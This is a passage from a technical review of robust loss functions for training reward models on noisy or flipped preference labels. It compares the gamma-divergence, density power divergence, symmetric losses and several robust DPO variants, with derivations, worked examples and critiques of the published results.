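Momozaki and Nakagawa (2023), in *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach*, extended the method to outcomes in ordered categories, such as "oppose", "neutral" and "approve". Their model adds random noise to a weighted sum of the predictors, and the outcome is the category in which the result falls. With two categories and logistic noise, this is logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. The six grades in HelpSteer3-Preference are also ordered categories.

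In categorical data, an outlier is a combination of category and predictors that does not fit the rest of the data, rather than a value far from the others. The model therefore assigns the category a very low probability given the predictors. Momozaki and Nakagawa give the examples of typing errors and survey respondents who answer incoherently because they don't care about the subject.

They proved that the ordinary posterior lacks posterior robustness whatever the noise distribution. Very heavy-tailed noise can solve the problem in linear regression, but not here. With a proper prior, both the gamma-divergence and the density power divergence give posterior robustness. The density power divergence succeeds here because its loss on an extremely improbable category approaches a constant, which has no effect on the posterior, whereas in the graphical model the corresponding term varies with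 the covariance.

The prior would need to be proper for preference labels too. Multiplying all scores by an ever larger number pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the gamma loss levels off, so a flat prior on unbounded weights would give a posterior with infinite total probability. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, warn more generally that bounded losses rule out such priors and need more data to overcome a badly chosen one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, corresponds to a normal prior and avoids the infinite total.

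Momozaki and Nakagawa tested the method on simulated datasets of 200 observations in five categories. Outliers had a predictor value of around 20 instead of around 0. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true coefficients when the noise was logistic.

| Share of outliers | Ordinary posterior | Ordinary posterior, Cauchy noise model | Density power, parameter 0.5 | Gamma, γ = 0.5 |
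|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 62.3% | 67.7% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 50.6% | 53.7% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two robust posteriors performed almost equally well, so these results give little reason to prefer the gamma-divergence. They also provide little evidence about reversed labels, because the contamination was in the predictor. At a predictor value of 20, the model typically gives any category but the highest a probability below 10⁻¹⁹, and raising that to the power 0.5 leaves almost no weight. A reversed label on a pair with a score difference of 4 has a probability of 0.018, so the same power leaves it a weight of 0.13.

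### How wide should the posterior be?

Multiplying a loss by a constant w does not move its minimum, but it changes the width of the posterior. Doubling w halves the variance. Unlike other losses, log loss has a natural scale because it comes from a probability. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri et al.) suggests several ways to choose w, such as matching the posterior's intervals to confidence intervals or deciding how many observations the prior is worth, but does not recommend one over the others.

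Jewson and colleagues argue for w = 1 when the loss comes from a divergence in its standard form. They accept that the posterior will then be wider than the ordinary one if the model is correct. Momozaki and Nakagawa follow this advice. But the standard form is partly a convention. Jewson and colleagues, for example, divide the original density power divergence by 1 + γ. Both versions tend to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as γ approaches zero, but with γ = 0.5 they give posterior variances that differ by a factor of 1.5.

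Setting w = 1 can make the gamma posterior's intervals too wide or too narrow. For a normal mean with known variance 1, γ = 0.5 and a large sample, the posterior variance is 1.5/n. The variance of the gamma estimate across clean datasets is 1.19/n, so a 95% interval contains the true mean about 97% of the time. If 40% of the data are distant outliers, the posterior variance is unchanged but the variance of the estimate rises to 1.99/n, and coverage falls to 91%. Onizuka and Hashimoto's formula, as printed, has no factor n, so their posterior would not keep narrowing as the sample grows.

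The weighted bootstrap largely avoids the problem because, with plentiful data, the spread of its draws matches the sampling variation of the estimate for any value of w. The good coverage in both sets of simulations therefore supports the bootstrap draws, not the width given by the formula itself.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared four ways to set the scale w, using ordinary likelihoods raised to a power. A method that Syring and Martin proposed in 2019 gave the best coverage. It resamples the data many times and adjusts w until 95% regions from the resampled datasets contain the original estimate 95% of the time. The method is slow, and there is no formal proof that it works. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes the number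 of samples it needs in high dimensions as prohibitive.

Changing w cannot correct a posterior centred on the wrong parameters. When Wu and Martin fitted logistic regressions to data that followed a very different curve, all four methods of choosing w had poor coverage. Wilde, Jewson and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data*, explain that lowering w reduces the influence of every observation equally, whereas a divergence-based loss mainly reduces the influence of improbable ones. The divergence-based loss therefore changes which parameters the posterior concentrates on.

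Newer proposals try to reduce computation or choose more of the settings from data. *Location--Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) shifts and rescales the draws after sampling, without a bootstrap or a search for w. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) infers both w and the robustness parameter from held-out data. A held-out set of preference labels would usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training set, unless someone had checked the labels carefully.

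### What this could add to a reward model

Each draw from a synthetic posterior would be a complete reward model. The spread of the score difference r(A) − r(B) across draws would show how firmly the data support a preference for answer A. A single reward model cannot show this, because a predicted preference of 55% may mean that people are divided or that the data contain few similar pairs. Developers could use the spread to decide which pairs need more labels, or to avoid training a language model toward high scores that rest on little evidence. With a robust loss, a few very improbable labels would not distort these estimates.

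Hashimoto and Sugasawa, Momozaki and Nakagawa, and Onizuka and Hashimoto did not test their methods on paired comparisons or reward models. Hashimoto and Sugasawa noted that the gamma loss has an explicit formula for logistic regression, where outliers are typically mislabelled cases, but left logistic regression to future work.

The largest obstacle is computation. Momozaki and Nakagawa used 2,000 bootstrap draws per dataset, which for a reward model would mean 2,000 training runs. Conventional sampling is also difficult. When they tried the widely used program Stan on a model with 20 predictors, the draws were far from the true values, and they report that this tends to happen above about 15 predictors. The theory behind the bootstrap also assumes far more observations than parameters, while a reward model may have billions of parameters and only tens of thousands of comparisons.

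Large networks also learn from small batches of data, which is a problem for the gamma loss because it weighs each observation against the total for the whole dataset. A small batch estimates that total poorly, and a batch of one leaves nothing to compare against. Losses that are plain sums over observations, such as Nakagawa and Hashimoto's version of the gamma loss and the density power divergence, avoid this problem. *Sampling from density power divergence-based generalized posterior distribution via stochastic optimization* (2025) proposes a sampler for the density power divergence posterior that uses stochastic optimization.

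It would be more practical to keep the language model fixed and sample only the final weights w, which turn its output h into the score w·h. This would reduce the problem to a logistic regression with perhaps a few thousand predictors, still much larger than the published simulations. The intervals would also leave out uncertainty about the language model's parameters.

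## What an outlier is when the data are comparisons

A preference label can only match or contradict the reward model's ranking of the two answers, so it can't lie far from the rest of the data the way a measurement can. The closest equivalent to a distant outlier is a label with a large negative margin, meaning that the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one.

Log loss gives such labels their full weight, and changing the assumed link between scores and probabilities does not solve the problem. In *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022) proved that no link makes maximum likelihood redescending in models of ordered categories, where "redescending" means that an outlier's influence falls toward zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. They also proved that the gamma-divergence and the density power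 divergence are redescending with all the common links.

### The gamma loss for one comparison

Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, used the gamma-divergence to fit logistic regressions to data with wrong labels. Their loss carries over directly to reward models, which learn by logistic regression on score differences. Hung and colleagues divide the probability of the observed label, σ(m), by a norm of the probabilities of both labels and raise the result to the power γ:

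[σ(m) / (σ(m)^(1+γ) + σ(−m)^(1+γ))^(1/(1+γ))]^γ.

Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the ratio σ(m)^(1+γ) / (σ(m)^(1+γ) + σ(−m)^(1+γ)) equals σ((1+γ)m). The whole expression is therefore σ((1+γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)), and the loss on one comparison is

L_γ(m) = −(1/γ) · σ((1+γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)).

Training minimises the average of L_γ over all comparisons. The gamma-divergence takes the logarithm of an average, but the logarithm doesn't change where the minimum is, so we can leave it out. This leaves a sum over comparisons, which works with small batches.

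Differentiating gives the gradient weight:

G_γ(m) = σ((1+γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)) · σ(−(1+γ)m).

| Margin m | Gradient weight, log loss | Gradient weight, γ = 1 | Share of the log-loss weight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 61% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 5% |

If the model separates two answers by 3 and the label contradicts it, the label loses about 95% of its weight. A flipped label on a near-tie keeps most of its weight. With γ = 1, a label at a margin of −0.5 has slightly more weight than one on an exact tie. The weight is greatest at a margin of log(γ/(1+γ))/(1+γ), which is −0.35 for γ = 1. The model gives a label at that margin a probability of 41%, so the labels with the most weight contradict the model only slightly.

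How much an extreme comparison can distort the fit depends on both its gradient weight and the factor ∇θ m in the gradient, which can be large. *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (Hayashi and Eguchi, 2025) therefore multiplies the weight by the size of the margin. In a linear model, this product measures how strongly a comparison acts to scale all the parameters up or down together. Under log loss, it is about 10 at a margin of −10 and about 20 at −20, so it has no upper limit even though the gradient weight never exceeds 1. Under the gamma loss with γ = 1, it peaks at about 0.32, near a margin of −1.3, and then falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative.

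### Right and wrong labels lose the same share

The last column of the table has the same value at m and −m. This follows from the formula for the weights, because for every γ

G_γ(−m) / G_γ(m) = e^m.

Log loss has the same ratio between the weights of a wrong and a correct label, so G_γ(m) = k_γ(m) · σ(−m), where σ(−m) is the log-loss weight and k_γ(m) depends on the size of the margin but not on its sign. The gamma loss therefore reduces the influence of confident pairs as a whole. On a pair that the model separates by 3, a wrong label loses 95% of its weight, but so does every correct label on the same pair, so one wrong label still offsets about 20 correct ones, as it does under log loss.

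Hung and colleagues compare their method with a model that Copas proposed in 1988, which assumes a constant flip rate and gives less weight to every case it is confident about, whether or not the label is right. Their own weight, σ((1+γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)), falls only when the label contradicts the model, and they count this as an advantage. But they multiply that weight by a residual, σ(−(1+γ)m), which is already close to zero for a correct label on a pair the model is confident about. Relative to log loss, the product reduces the gradient from either label by the same proportion.

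### The density power version and the limit of large γ

Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, worked out the density power divergence for logistic regression. With tuning parameter α, the loss on one comparison is, in Hayashi and Eguchi's scaling,

−(1/α) · σ(m)^α + (1/(1+α)) · [σ(m)^(1+α) + σ(−m)^(1+α)].

With α = 1 this is (1 − σ(m))² minus a constant, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which forecasters call the Brier score. Hayashi and Eguchi noticed that the gamma formula gives the same loss, apart from scale, when γ = −2. Some negative values of γ are unsafe, however. As γ approaches −1, the loss becomes proportional to e^(−m/2), which Eguchi identifies as the loss behind AdaBoost, a method for combining simple classifiers. This loss's gradient weight grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative, so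 it is much more sensitive to wrong labels than log loss.

The gradient weight of the density power loss is also a factor times σ(−m), where the factor is σ(m)σ(−m) · [σ(m)^(α−1) + σ(−m)^(α−1)]. The table shows the factor at a margin of 3 or −3 as a fraction of its value at a tie.

| Tuning parameter (γ or α) | Gamma loss | Density power loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
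| 2 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.33 |

Raising γ keeps reducing the weight of confident pairs. Raising α in the density power loss does this only up to a point, since α = 2 gives exactly the same estimates as α = 1, and larger values give confident pairs relatively more weight again. This is a reason to prefer the gamma loss for binary labels when strong protection is needed. When both parameters are 0.5, the two losses are much alike.

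Eguchi shows that when γ becomes very large, the loss counts errors. The term σ((1+γ)m)^(γ/(1+γ)) tends to 1 for every positive margin and to 0 for every negative one, so minimising the loss means minimising the number of labels that the model's scores contradict. The loss is also symmetric in this limit. An error count is difficult to minimise because it has no slope for training to follow. It also does not determine the scale of the scores, since doubling them all leaves the count unchanged. At γ = 10, a label at a margin of −0.5 already has a gradient weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.27 for a tie, so almost all the gradient comes from pairs with nearly equal scores.

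### An example in which the protection works

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter θ, whose true value is 1. In 900 comparisons, the better answer leads by one unit of some quality, so the margin in its favour is θ. In another 100, it leads by four units, so the margin is 4θ. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, but someone then flips 30% of the labels on the 100 pairs with the larger margin.

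Suppose also that the labels occur at exactly their expected frequencies. The better answer wins σ(1) = 73.1% of the close comparisons. It would win σ(4) = 98.2% of the wide ones, but after the flips it wins 0.7 × 98.2% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 69.3%. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

900 · k(θ) · (0.731 − σ(θ)) + 400 · k(4θ) · (0.693 − σ(4θ)) = 0,

where 400 is the number of wide pairs times their four units. For log loss, k is 1 everywhere.

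| Loss | Estimate of θ (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.56 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.97 |
| Gamma, γ = 2 | 1.00 |
| Density power, α = 1 | 0.93 |

Flipping the labels on 30 of 1,000 pairs nearly halves the log-loss estimate, while the gamma loss with γ = 1 almost recovers the true value. At θ = 1, the gamma loss's factor k is 0.42 for the close pairs and 0.019 for the wide ones, so the fit relies almost entirely on the close pairs, whose labels are clean. The fit predicts that the better answer wins 98% of the wide comparisons, but in the data the better answer wins 69% of them.

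This works because the close pairs are clean and share θ with the wide ones. If we instead flip 30% of the 900 close-pair labels and leave the wide pairs clean, log loss gives 0.54 and the gamma loss with γ = 1 gives 0.44. The gamma loss does worse because it reduces the weight of the clean wide pairs.

On clean data, the gamma loss with γ = 1 has an efficiency of about 87% in this example, because it makes little use of the wide pairs. If all margins were the same size, k would be the same for every comparison and the estimate would lose no precision. Ghosh and Basu report much larger drops in efficiency for the density power version, to 50% at α = 1 even when all margins are close to zero. Their own variance formula gives 100% in that case, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how much precision is lost by using a robust method.

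### Groups with a margin of their own

Now suppose that the model can choose a separate margin m for the 100 wide pairs without affecting its scores for any other pair. Let p be the share of their labels that favour the better answer. The average loss for the group is p · L_γ(m) + (1 − p) · L_γ(−m), and its derivative is

−p · G_γ(m) + (1 − p) · G_γ(−m) = G_γ(m) · [(1 − p) · e^m − p].

This is negative when e^m is below p/(1 − p) and positive when it is above. The only minimum is therefore at

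m = log(p / (1 − p)),

the log-odds of the observed frequency. The answer does not depend on γ, and log loss gives the same one. With p = 0.693, the fitted margin is 0.81 instead of 4. The gamma loss offers this group no protection at all, although the labels are the same as in the successful example. Its protection comes from parameters that comparisons share, together with cleaner comparisons elsewhere that determine those parameters.

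This derivation is a special case of a known property, though it does not come from the literature on reward models. Kanamori and Fujisawa note that the gamma loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the forecast with the best expected score is always the actual distribution of the data. *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (2016) gives the corresponding result for outcomes with finitely many values. If the data are contaminated and the model can represent the contaminated frequencies exactly, those frequencies are the best fit.

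Copas's model can recover the right margin in this group, but only if the analyst specifies that 30% of the labels are flipped. The analyst cannot infer this rate from the labels alone, because a 69% majority could also reflect honest disagreement.

The result suggests that the gamma loss gives a large network less protection the more freely the network can fit individual comparisons. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so p is either 1 or 0, and the best margin for a pair fitted separately is infinite in the direction of its label, even if the label is wrong. A network that can memorise its training data could approach that fit under either loss. Training only the final weights on top of a fixed language model forces comparisons to share parameters, provided that there are far more comparisons than weights. Training the whole network forces them to share much less.

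The gamma loss may still delay memorisation. If the network has already learned to rank a pair correctly by a margin of 4, a flipped label on that pair has a gradient weight of 0.018 with γ = 1, compared with 0.98 under log loss. The network would learn the wrong label much more slowly, and early stopping or weight decay could prevent it from learning the label at all. At the start of training, however, the flipped label has as much weight as any other. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network learns the general pattern before it learns the errors.

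### Flip rates and the bias term

Hung and colleagues also analysed flips whose probability varies from case to case. For a pair of answers A and B, let η_A be the probability that a label for B is flipped to A, and η_B the probability of the reverse. They proved that the observed labels follow a mixture in which a share 1 − η_A − η_B comes from the clean distribution. The rest comes from a distribution in which A wins with probability η_A/(η_A + η_B), regardless of the answers' quality. If both flip rates are 10%, a fifth of the labels behave like coin tosses.

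Fitting with the gamma loss then amounts to maximising a clean part plus a bias term:

η_A · σ((1+γ)s)^(γ/(1+γ)) + η_B · σ(−(1+γ)s)^(γ/(1+γ)).

As γ grows, this term approaches η_A on pairs where the model ranks A first and η_B on pairs where it ranks B first. If flips are equally likely in both directions on each pair, the term no longer depends on the model's parameters, even if the flip rate varies from pair to pair. If the two rates differ, the term favours ranking A first wherever η_A is larger. The method then requires the term to be small, so η_A must be negligible on average over the pairs where the model ranks A first, and η_B over the pairs where it ranks B first.

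Suppose that 30% of labels for B flip to A but labels for A never flip. If 40% of careful annotators prefer A, A's observed share is 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58%. A flexible model fitted to these labels will rank A above B, whatever the value of γ. The same happens for every pair on which A's true share lies between 29% and 50%.

Hung and colleagues conclude that, with equal flip rates, a large γ gives a consistent estimate of the true parameters, one that approaches them as the data grow. This can hold only for the ranking, not for the size of the margins. Equal flips bring the observed frequency on every pair closer to 50%, so at the true parameters every pair except an exact tie pulls its margin towards zero. This happens at any finite γ, because the factor k changes the strength of the pull but not its direction. If the flip rate is a constant η and γ is very large, the close pairs dominate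 and the fitted margins are about 1 − 2η times the true ones. The bias term flattens as γ grows, but so does the clean part, which in the limit depends only on the ranking.

*On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression* (Kawashima and Fujisawa, 2018) showed that a large γ is unnecessary if the wrong labels are improbable under the model. This is the same tail condition, except that the contamination ratio ε(x) may vary with the input x. Under this condition, the factor 1 − ε(x) only changes how much each input counts, so the true parameters remain the best fit overall.

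The wrong labels must be improbable under the competing parameter values too. In the example with a single θ, the close pairs rule out values of θ far below 1, so a flipped label on a wide pair remains improbable. If the wide pairs have their own margin, nothing rules out a margin of 0.81, at which the model gives a flipped label a probability of 31%.

The argument also depends on how one extends the gamma-divergence to regression. Hung and colleagues normalise each observation separately. Kawashima and Fujisawa's earlier version averages the normalising term over all inputs, and in logistic regression it can lose its robustness when the error rate varies with the input. Kawashima and Fujisawa compared the two on 1,000 simulated observations with five predictors. With 40% outliers and γ = 1, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.055 with separate normalisation and 0.648 with the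 average. They write that the averaged version had the smaller errors, but the errors they report are smaller for separate normalisation, as their theory predicts. These outliers were very easy to recognise, since the true model gave their labels a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Simulations with wrong labels and the Pima data

Hung and colleagues tested their method on medical records of women of Pima heritage, which contain eight measurements per person. In each simulation they drew the measurements of 500 people, generated true labels from a logistic model and flipped some of them. They used four patterns of error:

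- Flip rates that depended only on the true label.
- Flip rates that were equal in both directions but rose with the predicted probability of a positive label.
- Flip rates that depended on random combinations of the measurements.
- Flip rates that were higher in certain regions of the data.

They repeated each simulation 500 times and measured how well each method classified new cases with clean labels. With few errors, Copas's constant-flip model did best and the gamma loss was close behind. With many errors, the gamma loss did best under all four patterns. It beat a density power version even though they tuned that version using clean labels and chose γ from the contaminated data alone. The average γ they selected rose from about 1.3 when errors were rare to between 2.3 and 2.5 under heavier contamination. At values above 1, the density power loss cannot reduce the weight of confident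 cases as much as the gamma loss can, which may explain much of the difference.

Another method assumed that errors are most common near the decision boundary, which in preference data would mean on close calls. When this assumption was false, the method sometimes did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Hung and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming a particular pattern of errors, but none of their four patterns concentrated errors on close calls. That pattern is plausible in preference data, since people are less consistent when they judge one answer only slightly better.

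The simulated cases were also unusually clear. Hung and colleagues drew each coefficient from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. With eight standardised measurements and an intercept, the typical margin was around 4, and two careful annotators working independently would agree about 96% of the time at that margin. Annotators of real preference data agree much less often. If every pair had the same margin, 70% agreement would correspond to a margin of about 1.5. At that margin, a flipped label keeps a quarter of its log-loss gradient with γ = 1 and half of it with γ = 0.5.

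In a separate test, Hung and colleagues examined coefficient estimates with γ = 2 and flip rates of 5% and 10%. Estimates of three coefficients with true values of 1, −1 and 1 averaged 1.009, −0.999 and 1.014. In a very large sample, the flips should have shrunk the estimates by roughly 15% to 20%. Logistic regression tends to overestimate the size of coefficients in small samples, and the estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so this bias may have cancelled out the shrinkage.

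Hayashi and Eguchi ran a simpler test with 400 observations and two predictors. They replaced a randomly chosen share of the labels with labels from the reversed model, which is equivalent to flipping them. Averaged over 1,000 datasets, maximum likelihood classified new cases less accurately than the robust losses. The more labels they replaced, the better the losses with stronger weighting performed.

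Hung and colleagues also analysed the real diabetes labels in the Pima data. In ordinary logistic regression, the number of pregnancies, glucose, body mass index and family history predicted diabetes. With the gamma loss, blood pressure and insulin also had significant effects, although the confidence intervals were generally wider. They then flagged labels with very low weight under the fitted model as possible errors. Among people who were already labelled diabetic or were reclassified as diabetic, the measurements predicted whose labels had been flagged, with an AUC of 0.925 (0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation).

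That result is weak evidence about real labelling errors. The method flags people because their measurements do not fit their labels, so the measurements will predict the flags to some extent. Nobody rechecked the diagnoses, and a person with high glucose and a high body mass index may not have diabetes.

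## Random flips, symmetric losses and the tests of Hölder-DPO

Suppose that a share p of careful annotators prefer answer A and that random flips reverse each label with probability e. The share of labels that favour A then becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

Randomly flipping each label with probability e multiplies every majority's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, a preference of 98% becomes 69%, 88% becomes 65% and 55% becomes 52%. As long as e is below 0.5, no majority is reversed and larger majorities stay larger than smaller ones.

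If a reward model could fit each pair's margin separately, log loss would still rank every pair correctly, but with margins that are too small. However, margins are differences between scores, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 4. After 30% of the labels flip, the log-odds of these three comparisons are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81, which no three scores can match because the first two sum to 1.26. The model can only approximate them, and when many comparisons share a few parameters, the approximation can reverse rankings.

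### How random flips can reverse a ranking under log loss

The following example adapts one that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published in 2008. A reward model scores each answer by adding w₁ times its first feature to w₂ times its second. Before any flips the better answer always wins, and the comparisons fall into three groups:

- In 25% of pairs, the better answer leads by 20 units on the first feature and ties on the second.
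- In another 25%, it leads by 1 unit on the first feature and by 5 on the second.
- In the remaining 50%, it leads by 1 unit on the first feature and trails by 1 on the second.

A model that uses only the first feature ranks every pair correctly. But if 20% of the labels flip, then even with unlimited data, log loss is lowest at w₁ = 0.08 and w₂ = 0.13. The margins in favour of the better answer are then 1.64, 0.73 and −0.05, so the model ranks half of all pairs incorrectly.

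To see why, take a pair whose clean label has margin m. Its expected log loss after the flips is

(1 − e)L(m) + eL(−m) = (1 − 2e)L(m) + e[L(m) + L(−m)].

The first term is the clean loss times a constant. The bracket is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4, and it keeps growing as the margin increases, so the flips act as a penalty on large margins. In the example, the penalty keeps w₁ small because the first group multiplies w₁ by 20. The model then uses w₂ to fit the second group, which worsens its fit to the third.

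In this example, the gamma loss with γ = 1 is lowest at w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ almost exactly 0, where every pair is in the right order. Its version of the bracket also favours small margins, but the effect is bounded. As the margin goes from zero to infinity, the bracket rises by a fraction 2^(1/(1+γ)) − 1 of the loss's full range. This fraction is 41% for γ = 1, 26% for γ = 2 and 7% for γ = 10.

### Symmetric losses

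A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. The expected loss after random flips is then

(1 − e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(m) + eK.

Flips only rescale the clean loss and add a constant, so a model with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on flipped labels. The best model in any set of candidates therefore stays the same, whether the set contains linear models with two weights or large neural networks, and finding it doesn't require knowing e. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson published this argument for ordinary classification in 2015, and Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to preference labels in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

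Symmetric losses include the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses, all functions of the margin m. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is linear everywhere.

A symmetric loss has the same slope at margins m and −m, so a correct label and a wrong one on the same pair produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions. This is its main difference from log loss and the gamma loss, under which one wrong label on a pair with a margin of 4 offsets about 55 correct ones. Under a symmetric loss, the wrong label offsets exactly one correct label, so the margin moves in the direction of the majority label.

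The disadvantage is that a 51% majority and a 99% majority have the same best margin. If a share p of the labels favour the better answer, the expected loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(m) + (1 − p)K. For any p above one half, this is lowest where ℓ is lowest, which for the sigmoid loss is at an infinite margin. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size.

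They also proved that a reward only needs to rank all answers correctly to give some improvement. If a language model maximises such a reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, its answers will have a higher average true reward than the reference model's. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not imply that the result is the best language model one could train.

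### Unequal flip rates

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that their result covers unequal flip rates. They allow labels for the first answer and labels for the second to flip at different rates, both below 0.5, and argue that swapping the two answers at random turns the two rates into one.

The argument works if the answers appear in random order, because annotators who favour whichever answer comes first will then help A as often as B. The argument fails for the example that Nishimori and colleagues use as motivation, in which annotators favour GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. Their proof averages the flip rate over all pairs, but the next step requires the same rate on each pair. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first, 40% of careful annotators prefer it, and 30% of the labels against it flip. These flip rates meet the theorem's conditions, but GPT-4's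 answer wins 58% of the labels, so a symmetric loss ranks it first even though most careful annotators prefer the other answer.

Flip rates may also be higher on close calls, a case that Nishimori and colleagues leave to future work. If flips are equally likely in both directions on each pair, the majority preference on every pair stays the same. But a symmetric loss then weights each pair by 1 − 2e, where e is that pair's flip rate, so the best model can still change if no candidate ranks every pair correctly.

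### Competing losses and what they assume

Label smoothing assumes that every label is correct with probability 1 − c. Eric Mitchell proposed it for direct preference optimisation in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). The loss is (1 − c)L(m) + cL(−m). For a single label, it is lowest at a margin of log((1 − c)/c), which is 2.2 for c = 0.1, so the model never becomes completely confident. Flips shrink the fitted probabilities towards 50%, and smoothing shrinks them further instead of undoing the effect. If flips have turned a 98% preference into 69%, smoothing with c = 0.3 lowers the fitted probability to 58%.

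Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the second term:

[(1 − c)L(m) − cL(−m)] / (1 − 2c).

If c equals the true flip rate, the average of this loss over the random flips is exactly L(m), the clean log loss. Unlike a symmetric loss, this debiased loss recovers the size of the margins as well as their order. But it requires the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the rate is known in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. They also calculate that reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. The loss on a single comparison also falls without limit as its margin grows, so a network flexible enough to fit each label separately has no finite best margin.

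Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes only that the distribution one wants to learn is not too far from the distribution of the data. Its loss is

−β′ · log[average of σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a positive setting. Writing γ for 1/β′ turns this into −(1/γ) · log[average of σ(m)^γ], which is the part of the gamma-divergence that depends on the data, without the normalising term. With β′ = 1, minimising it over the full dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, so in that case Dr. DPO tolerates random flips exactly.

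Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that wrong labels are rare but may be deliberate. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison an adjustment δ, so that the probability of its label becomes σ(m + δ), and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. A comparison that fits badly can then buy a large adjustment instead of distorting the reward model. The best adjustment is

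δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

Substituting this into the gradient gives a weight equal to the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. R³M therefore caps the weight of an improbable label at λ but never reduces it to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that the estimated rewards can be as accurate as with clean data, up to a constant factor, if the number of corrupted comparisons does not exceed the number of rewards to estimate. A constant rate of random flips violates this condition once the dataset is large enough. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that the best adjustment is always zero. The method is then identical to log loss with bounded rewards, so the theorem does not establish an advantage over log loss.

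The table compares the gradient weights of these losses. A negative weight means that the label pushes its own margin down.

| Loss | Label contradicts the model, m = −4 | Tie, m = 0 | Label agrees with the model, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Label smoothing, c = 0.3 | 0.682 | 0.200 | −0.282 |
| Debiased loss, c = 0.3 | 1.732 | 1.250 | 0.768 |
| R³M, λ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
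| Gamma loss, γ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.354 | 0.0003 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

Compared with log loss, the debiased loss raises the weights of wrong and correct labels by the same amount, so at a margin of 4 a wrong label offsets only about two correct ones. On a clear pair, the gamma loss gives both labels very little weight, and the sigmoid loss gives them equal, small weights.

### The theory behind Hölder-DPO

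Hölder-DPO, introduced in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), is the closest published method to the gamma loss for training on preferences. (The first author is Masahiro Fujisawa, not the Hironori Fujisawa of the earlier work on the gamma-divergence.) The method trains a language model directly on comparisons, so the margin m is the difference between two implicit rewards.

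Hölder-DPO replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind log loss with the density power divergence, a member of the Hölder family that Kanamori and Fujisawa studied. Fujisawa and colleagues chose it because it also lets them estimate the share of wrong labels.

They derived the influence of flipped labels on the trained parameters. Leaving out factors that do not depend on the flipped labels, it is the size of the average of

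σ(m)^γ · σ(−m) · ∇θ m,

where m is the margin of a flipped label. Without the factor σ(m)^γ, this is the influence under ordinary DPO. As the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, m goes to minus infinity and σ(m)^γ goes to zero. The influence then vanishes, provided that the gradients of the language model are bounded, so the method is redescending.

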